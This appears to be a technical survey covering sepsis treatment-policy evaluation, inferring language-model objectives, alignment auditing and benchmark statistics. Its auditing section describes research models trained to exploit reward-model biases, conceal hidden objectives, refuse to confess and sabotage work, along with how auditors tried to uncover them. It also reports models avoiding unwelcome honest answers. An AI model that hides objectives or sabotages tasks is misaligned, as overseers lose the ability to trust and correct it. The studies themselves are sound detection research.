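For the policy that never treats, the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given is just the dose given. Sicker patients receive more and die more often, so mortality is lowest at a difference of zero whatever the drug does. The other policies give similar curves because of how the team divided the doses into ranges. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every range except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. A policy's recommendation is therefore hard to distinguish from no treatment unless it recommends the highest range.

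### When the reward carries the patient's prognosis

Fitted-Q evaluation avoids the shortage of matching patients, but it can credit a treatment with a recovery that was likely anyway. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) traced such a case using records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six combinations of statins and drugs that prevent blood clots, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

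The effective sample size for importance sampling was only 94, even with just two steps, because some treatments were rare. A rare treatment produces a huge weight, as a long stay does. Rhee therefore relied on fitted-Q evaluation and varied the reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
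| Three-month outcome compared with prognosis | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and early deterioration both compared with prognosis | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

For the last two rows, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 facts, such as the initial severity of the stroke, but not from treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability, so a patient with a mild stroke no longer earned a high reward just for doing as well as expected.

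Doctors treat mild and severe strokes differently. If the evaluation model doesn't completely separate the effects of severity from those of treatment, the treatments that mild patients usually receive will seem to cause good outcomes, and the model will assign a high value to a policy that recommends them more widely. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*.

The test subtracts f(x₀), the prediction from a patient's initial condition x₀, from the final reward. This lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, because the choice of policy doesn't affect patients' condition before treatment starts. With a perfect evaluation method, the estimated gain over the doctors would therefore not change. A large change suggests that the original estimate included differences in prognosis as well as the effect of treatment.

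Rhee's main comparison isn't quite that clean, because the standard reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The corrected reward dropped both, so some of the fall may come from those changes. A second comparison, on 35,744 patients with a one-year outcome, is closer to the ideal. Subtracting the average outcome gave a gain of 0.0133, and subtracting each patient's predicted outcome gave −0.0004.

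A common sensitivity check had raised no alarm. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

Rhee obtained a high E-value, 18.37, for the gain of 0.0101. An E-value measures robustness to factors missing from the data, so it doesn't address stroke severity, which was in the records and affected the result through the reward. A gain in policy value also isn't a risk ratio, so Rhee derived one by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. That ratio, and therefore the E-value, grows with statistical precision even if the effect stays the same size. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

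The policy may still have helped, since the corrected estimate's 95% interval runs from −0.0024 to 0.0075, which includes the original 0.0069. By Rhee's estimate, the prediction model may also have absorbed up to 27% of the treatments' real benefit. Correcting the outcome but not the penalty for deterioration gave −0.0065, significantly worse than the doctors, so the result is sensitive to details of the reward. Any real gain was tiny. Even 0.0101 is only about 0.06 points on the disability scale, and Rhee takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

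This is one analysis of one registry, and it concerns strokes rather than sepsis. The AI Clinician also learned from raw survival, which depends heavily on how ill patients were at the start. Rhee found no comparable test of the reward in the AI Clinician's published evaluation or in two other widely cited medical studies.

### Sepsis policies since 2025

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), addresses the narrower question of when to start one drug. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used 3,608 patients from California to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

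The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would have started it earlier. Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

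The E-value was 1.46, so a fairly modest unrecorded factor could explain the result. The records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, and either might matter that much. The association also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or discounted later rewards more heavily. The reward was partly for lower doses of norepinephrine. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so the policy could earn some reward for this known effect even if no more patients survived.

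*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

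Step length matters for sepsis policies generally. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compares steps of one, two, four and eight hours, because the customary four hours may blur changes in a patient's condition. Shorter steps track the patient's condition more closely but add more ratios to the product. Even if a policy had a 98% chance of agreeing with doctors each hour, only 9% of patients would have received treatment that matched it for 120 hours.

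In November 2026, Pei, Bo and colleagues applied the same methods to a language model in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate doctors' choices among the 25 actions. At each step it proposes eight actions, and a separate value model picks one, much as in best-of-N sampling. This design keeps the policy fairly close to what doctors do and gives an exact probability for every action, which importance sampling requires and free-text advice doesn't provide.

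With rewards of 1 for survival and −1 for death, a doubly robust estimator gave the policy a value of 0.881 on 500 test patients, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. The estimated gain was 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted-Q evaluation gave a smaller gain of 0.118.

The effective sample size was 1.9. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight, and 47% of the individual ratios were so extreme that the doubly robust estimator capped them. The interval looks narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from training the models. The doubly robust and fitted-Q estimates are far from independent, because the doubly robust one is built on the same fitted-Q models and had almost no usable weights. Pei and colleagues nonetheless treat agreement between the two as more informative than either alone, since one is sensitive to extreme weights and the other to extrapolation.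 At a second hospital, in Beijing, the gain was 0.058 and its interval included zero.

Staying close to the doctors didn't solve the problem either. Pei and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network only to imitate them, and its effective sample size was 2.5 out of 500. Evaluators have to estimate from the records how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. Small differences between those estimates and the network's probabilities multiply at every step, until a few patients dominate the result.

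Because the value estimates are so fragile, some researchers examine a policy's behaviour directly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that neither fitted-Q evaluation nor measuring how well a policy imitates doctors can detect whether the policy follows clinical principles. It proposes altering patients' measurements in controlled ways and checking the policy's response against treatment guidelines. This check can expose a dangerous policy, but a policy that passes may still be no better than the doctors.

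### Tests with doctors and patients

The AI Clinician's developers have gone beyond testing it on old records. In a first study, XP1, they ran it in "shadow mode", showing off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of de-identified patient data from British hospitals. This let them check the safety of its advice without affecting anyone's treatment.

The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, is registered to test whether a system that runs in real time at the bedside works in practice in four intensive-care units. The planned 64 participants include both patients and doctors. The study is meant to prepare for a large randomised trial that would test whether patients do better. A randomised trial avoids both of the problems that make the estimates from records unreliable, because patients actually receive the care being tested and are assigned to it at random. Kalimouttou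 and colleagues likewise say that their vasopressin policy needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

### What the records can support

Gottesman and colleagues argue that it would be unethical not to use hospital records that could improve patients' health, and compare ignoring them to telling doctors to learn only from their own patients. They recommend using the records to look for the best of the decisions that doctors already make, and for small changes to current practice that are worth exploring further. They don't expect an algorithm to find a superb treatment that doctors never tried.

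Importance sampling works better for such changes. Suppose a policy follows the doctors' own probabilities everywhere except at one decision per stay, where it always takes an option that doctors choose 70% of the time. The ratios at all other steps are 1, so 70% of patients count, all with the same weight. In Gottesman's test set that would be about 2,700 patients instead of 25. A policy that gives doctors several reasonable options also keeps more patients in the calculation than one that recommends a single dose, and it leaves the final choice to a doctor who can see the patient.

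A larger effective sample doesn't remove confounding. To address confounding, the team relies on clinicians to judge whether the records include what doctors consider when they choose a treatment. That judgment is easier for one well-understood decision than for every dose of two treatments over several days.

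## Working out what a language model is pursuing from its outputs

Analysts tried to infer the goals of Zurcher and the taxi drivers from their behavior. People can use the same methods to infer what a language model is pursuing by observing it.

Developers may not know what a model is pursuing even though they wrote its reward. Training uses the reward only to decide how to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next word is, and doesn't copy the reward function into the model. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *The Alignment Auditor* that the goals that emerge from training are not explicitly encoded anywhere. These goals may also differ from what the developers intended. For example, Meta's heart-trained chatbots learned to say goodbye, though nobody set out to reward farewells.

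Outputs are evidence of what a model pursues, but any finite sample fits several objectives. A chatbot that is never rude may be avoiding insults, swear words, or whatever a particular toxicity classifier flags. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), an early application of inverse reinforcement learning to language models, describes a standard method that looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin. Finding one such reward doesn't show how many others would also fit.

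### Two candidate rewards and five replies

*Bayesian IRL* keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed behaviour under each reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If several rewards still have substantial probability, the data aren't sufficient to identify which one is right.

Suppose developers have trained a chatbot to be less rude, and an auditor can compare its replies with those it gave before training. The auditor starts with even odds on two candidate rewards, one that subtracts 2 points for an insult and one that subtracts 2 points for a swear word. The auditor treats each pair of replies as a choice of the new reply over the old one, following the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

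| New reply | Old reply | Likelihood, insult reward | Likelihood, swearing reward | Probability of swearing reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (three pairs) | Insult with a swear word | 0.88 each | 0.88 each | 50% |
| Polite | Friendly, with a swear word | 0.50 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Insult without swearing | Friendly, with a swear word | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93% |

Three thousand pairs like the first three would still leave the odds between the two rewards even, because both make the same prediction about such pairs. The last two pairs are informative because they separate insults from swearing.

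The calculation can only divide probability among the candidates it starts with. If the chatbot is avoiding whatever a classifier flags, and that objective isn't among the candidates, the auditor may still end up nearly certain of the swearing reward. The likelihood also assumes that the chatbot is reasonably good at pursuing its objective. Without some such assumption, the opposite reward would be just as plausible because of the planner–reward ambiguity.

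### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues tested this approach on models whose training objective they had chosen. They trained seven language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, by reinforcement learning to continue prompts without toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. For each prompt, the auditor sees a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and another from the original model.

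The inferred reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the text o. Every weight starts with a normal prior centred on zero. If Δφ is the difference between the two texts in a pair, the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{pairs}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi_i)},$$

where α plays the role of β. The team approximated it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They repeated the audit on models trained for helpfulness, with a helpfulness model as the true reward.

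| Test of the inferred reward | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: picks the trained model's text from a pair | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Toxicity: ranks a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 83% | 92% |
| Helpfulness: picks the trained model's text from a pair | 72.5% | 72.9% |

An accuracy of about 75% is better than it looks, because in many pairs neither text was toxic. Before training, the models wrote toxic continuations for only 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts.

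Such an audit produces thousands of weights, which nobody can read as a description of a goal. Bou and colleagues could tell that their reward penalised toxicity because they compared its scores with toxicity labels. With an unknown objective, an auditor would first have to guess what to compare the scores with. The method is therefore better suited to checking a suspected objective than to discovering an unknown one.

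To narrow the posterior, the team split the data into five equal rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell in every round and ended at −897, compared with −196 for a single-round version. The two versions were about equally accurate.

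This number may not show how well the data identify the reward. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference between them must come from the approximation. The approximation also ignores correlations between weights. Suppose insults and swear words always appear together, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, and the variance of each can't fall below 0.5. But the approximation in effect calculates each weight's variance as if the other weight were known, so it gives values close to zero and can hide the ambiguity that the audit is meant to reveal.

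The log-determinant also adds up over all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so −897 corresponds to a typical variance of about 0.65. For Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 4,096, the team reports −1,285 and concludes that the reward is easier to identify in the larger model. But the typical variance there is about 0.73, slightly larger than in the 1B model.

The posterior can also flag texts on which the plausible rewards disagree. To imitate shortcuts, the team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected output above a clean one 86–88% of the time, compared with 63–71% for the average inferred reward, 55–58% for the toxicity classifier, and 50% for guessing. The classifier is a weak baseline for detecting odd keywords because it was built to detect toxicity.

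The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, which the team takes as evidence that the auditor knows where its inferences are unreliable. Most of that correlation follows from the formula. If σᵢ² is the variance of weight i, the variance of the reward is

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2,$$

which grows with distance from the centre of the training data whatever the model is pursuing. It can warn an auditor that a text is unfamiliar, but simply measuring the distance might do almost as well.

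In the final test, the team trained the original Llama-3.2-1B on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model clearly over-optimised, avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text and, averaged over five runs, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is the best evidence that the method recovered something useful, but it doesn't show that the inferred and true rewards are the same, since a penalty on swear words might also have passed the test. As with potential shaping at the bus depot, rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one setting can lead to different behaviour in another.

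### Models with a planted objective

If an audit of an ordinary model finds no hidden objective, the model may not have one, or the auditors may have missed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting an objective themselves and asking others to look for it.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover a language model's hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models and to keep this objective secret. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, looked for it using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training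 data, which suggests the data mattered a great deal, although one team is weak evidence.

People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which worked on the same model. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour into some versions with example conversations and into others with documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

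The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
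| Writing the start of the target's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the second model's help, the three best tools were no better than chat alone, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it. The honesty tool made results worse because the altered models often falsely reported misbehaviour, and the agent followed these false leads.

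Success depended as much on how the behaviour had been planted as on the tool. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training not to confess. On the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, audits succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. With plain-text completion, audits of the easiest group succeeded 86.6% of the time, probably because it led the models to produce documents like those they had trained on. If so, the agent was partly recovering the training data, which had also helped the human teams in 2025.

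Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the score doesn't penalise an agent that would also flag a harmless model. In a 2026 test of its own pre-release audit, Anthropic included two harmless models alongside three that it had trained to sabotage work inside the company. A human auditor working with an agent had to tell them apart. Including harmless models lets a test measure false alarms as well as misses.

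A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an unplanned objective may be spread more widely. But planting can also make an objective harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and they gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better one interpretability tool revealed its rule. Success rates on planted objectives are therefore a doubtful guide to how often auditors would find a real one, and could be too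 high or too low.

### Is there a stable objective to find?

Inferring an objective makes sense only if the model pursues roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next. Researchers usually test this by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking for cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 models and found that larger models produced fewer cycles, with a rate below 1% in the largest. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), between 0% and 4.3% of the triples tested contained cycles, depending on the model.

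Most such tests use hypothetical outcomes, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to start on whichever task they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. When they chose between questions, the more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that favoured options in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the second figure is compatible with no relationship.

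A model can avoid cycles in its preferences over a fixed list of outcomes and still choose inconsistently when those outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote a sequence of seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A consistent model should never choose an outcome less often as it improves. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the sequences, with individual configurations ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

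The 59.5% consistency rate reflects a strict test, in which one small dip across six steps fails the whole sequence. If dips were independent, an 8% chance of one at each step would produce about that result. For 95.1% of the outcomes, the desirability of a version also helped to predict held-out choices. So the models respond to what makes an outcome better, but unreliably. Letting them reason first helped more than using a larger model. In the smallest GPT-5.4 model, reasoning raised the share of consistent sequences from 25.3% to 58.2%, while the largest scored 41.3% without it. Consistency was lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree.

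Other tests give similarly mixed results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested each of five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas. In 36 of the 60 cases, the choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but only eight cases met a stricter test that required the model to apply its ranking decisively. No model passed on all 12 sets, and the results varied with the severity of the dilemma and the order of the options. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six trade-offs specific to AI, and found a significant link between the stakes and the model's choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

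In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The difference between a model's prices for two flights should match its estimate of the price change that would make the user indifferent between them. The two often differed, and averaging repeated answers didn't fix this. This is weaker evidence against the models having stable objectives, because they were estimating someone else's preferences.

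Even consistent choices may be weak evidence of what a model will do in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so they could detect extra effort. The rankings described how the models answer questions about outcomes, but they didn't act as goals in the writing tasks.

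Preferences inferred from a model's actions in one setting seem to predict its behaviour in others better than preferences measured by questionnaires and choice tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs and with the environment. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each of these, together with its decision errors, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating its last move. How well this method separates preferences from errors depends on their list of possible errors. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. To predict how a language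 model will act as an agent, an auditor should therefore probably study it while it acts, in situations as close as possible to those it will face.

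## Testing research judgement with 92 pairs of proposals

An AI system that helps with safety research has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and there is no answer key for that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. Its benchmark, released in August 2026, has 92 pairs of research proposals and measures how often a model picks the proposal a researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the researchers' choices. The team estimates that other researchers would match 77%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

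### How the pairs were made

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues first gave it 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, and had it infer questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals for each question and helped narrow them down to three per question, 135 in all.

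Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Each proposal had four readers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The initial scores were nearly useless as labels, because researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. When a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, colleagues from outside that discussion agreed 68% of the time.

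The benchmark keeps only pairs that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. That gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team randomly dropped pairs until no proposal appeared more than ten times, which left 92. In most pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and often no second researcher had read both. The team therefore estimated human accuracy by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who labelled the pair. These scores matched the label on 77.4% of the 85 pairs without ties. Agreement ranged from 70% to 82% with other random choices of which pairs to drop.

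The team asked the models to estimate the probability that a particular researcher had scored one proposal higher than the other. It asked about each pair four times, with the proposals in both orders and with and without the original questions, and averaged the answers. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. The models seem to have rewarded proposals for answering the question, although the team had told them to ignore that.

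### What 60% of 92 can show

The standard error of a score of 60% on 92 independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would get 55 or more pairs right, as Fable 5 did, about 4% of the time. But the best of 19 independent guessers would do that about half the time. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and pure guessing would give 5.2. Some of the spread may still be real, since models that often give the same answers should have more similar scores than independent guessers.

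A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. To separate 60% from chance at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

pairs, and to separate 55% from chance it needs about 780. With 92 pairs, the power to detect a true accuracy of 60% is just under one half.

The rerun is therefore weak evidence that newer models judge research worse than Fable 5 does. Any score between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. A score well below 40% would be unlikely to come from guessing, and would suggest that the model tends to disagree with the researchers.

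The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the 17-point difference would be about 4 to 31 points. But on the 52 pairs that remain after excluding the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### More answers, shared proposals and shared labellers

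Asking a model about each pair many times is cheap, but it removes only part of the error. If the model gets pair i right with probability pᵢ, and the score averages K answers to each of n pairs, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. With one answer per pair, the standard error of its accuracy is 5.1 points. More answers per pair reduce the error, but never below 3.1 points. They don't reduce it at all for a model that always gives the same answer to the same pair. Fable 5 is close to that, because its probabilities moved by only about 4 points on average when the team repeated a query.

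The pairs also overlap. Forty of the 92 involve one of four proposals, so misjudging one of these can cost a model up to ten pairs. When the team removed those 40 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 56% to 40%, which means it had matched about three quarters of them. Afrin and Shihab's formula for correlated judges in an ensemble extends to such groups. If results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the pairs are worth about

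$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where m is the size of the group that the average pair belongs to. Treating each frequent proposal as a group of ten and every other pair as independent gives m = 4.9.

Grouping the labels by labeller gives much larger groups. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and the top three together supplied 79, which gives m = 26.5. This matters if the score is meant to predict agreement with researchers in general, because a model's choices may happen to match one person's taste. The correlations in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

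| Grouping | Assumed ρ | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% interval for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92 | 50–70% |
| Frequent proposals | 0.1 | 66 | 48–72% |
| Frequent proposals | 0.3 | 42 | 45–75% |
| Labellers | 0.05 | 40 | 45–75% |

An evaluator with the individual results can calculate a *clustered standard error* without guessing ρ:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (x_i - \bar x)\Big)^2,$$

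where xᵢ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and c runs over the groups. Errors that go the same way within a group add up before squaring, so they count for more. The formula needs many groups, and six labellers are too few. Another option is to resample whole groups at random and see how much the score varies. Baig and colleagues did this with the questions when they calculated error bars for human agreement.

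### If some labels are wrong

Suppose a share q of the labels is right, and a model picks the truly better proposal with probability a. It matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected match is

$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{m - (1-q)}{2q - 1}.$$

If 23% of the labels are wrong at random, a 60% match corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.37/0.54, or about 69%. The denominator is the same factor J that measured the quality of automatic checkers. Dividing by it also widens the interval, to between 50% and 87%.

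But the 77% measures how often researchers agreed with the labels, which can differ from how often the labels were right. If everyone's errors are independent, 23% of the labels can be wrong only if the held-out researchers made no mistakes. If they were wrong as often as the labellers, both would be right about 87% of the time, and Fable 5's true accuracy would be 64%. The labels are probably more accurate than 87%, because they had to pass a confidence filter and the held-out scores did not. If every label is right, Fable 5's true accuracy is the measured 60%.

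The correction fails when the model and the labellers make the same mistakes. If both favour a well-written proposal over a more useful one, they agree on pairs where both are wrong, and the formula raises the model's accuracy when it should lower it. The correction also fails when neither proposal is better. The team used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements between researchers. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, which is roughly a random error. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about empirical questions, such as whether a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, so neither was necessarily wrong.

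### Getting more out of a small test

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for better probabilistic metrics and more use of measurement theory. Several standard tools would suit a test like TASTE.

A *paired comparison* of two models uses only the pairs on which one was right and the other wrong. If model A alone was right on b pairs and model B alone on c, then

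$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time when the models are equally good. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort, a gain of about 11 pairs. If 18 answers improved and 7 got worse, z is 2.2, and the gain is significant. If 28 improved and 17 got worse, z is 1.6, and it isn't. The two percentages alone can't show which of these happened.

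*Bayesian intervals* help when the usual standard error formula fails. One researcher's seven most confident preferences all agreed with those of held-out colleagues, so the formula gives an agreement rate of 100% with a standard error of zero. A Bayesian analyst might start by treating every agreement rate as equally likely. After s agreements and f disagreements, the rate then follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. For seven agreements out of seven, the central 95% of this distribution is 63% to 99.7%.

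The prior can also draw on other models' scores. With a uniform prior, Fable 5's interval is 50% to 69%. With a prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 48% to 62%. The narrower interval is only as reliable as the assumption that all the models are close to chance.

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together:

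$$P(\text{model } j \text{ gets item } i \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)}.$$

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With aᵢ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the model playing against the question. Each item contributes aᵢ²P(1−P) to the information about a model's ability, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. At even odds, one item with a = 2 is therefore as informative as sixteen with a = 0.5. A test-maker can keep the informative items, and can recheck the label of any item that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones. (For tests with two options, analysts often add a floor of one half for guessing.)

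This wouldn't work on the published TASTE scores because they don't establish that any of the models is better than another, so a fitted aᵢ would mostly reflect chance. Adding the human researchers as test-takers might widen the range of ability enough.

### Adding a model's labels without adding its bias

Suppose a team wants to know how often researchers would prefer a new AI agent's proposals to an old one's. It can afford human labels for 100 pairs, and an AI judge can label 10,000. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the judge to correct for the luck of the human sample:

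$$\hat\mu = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

ȳₙ is the share of the n human-labelled pairs on which people prefer the new agent. f̄ₙ is the judge's share on the same pairs, f̄_N is its share on the N others, and λ is how far the team relies on the judge. If people prefer the new agent on 56% of the 100 pairs, and the judge prefers it on 66% of these and on 70% of the rest, then by the judge's standard the sample was 4 points too hard on the new agent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60%. The judge's bias affects both of its averages equally and cancels, for any λ fixed in advance, provided the 100 pairs were chosen at random.

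With the best λ and very many judge labels, n human labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. If both choose each agent half the time and agree on a share A of pairs, ρ is 2A − 1. In that case, 100 human labels are worth 104 if the judge agrees with people on 60% of pairs, 141 at 77%, and about 530 at 95%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

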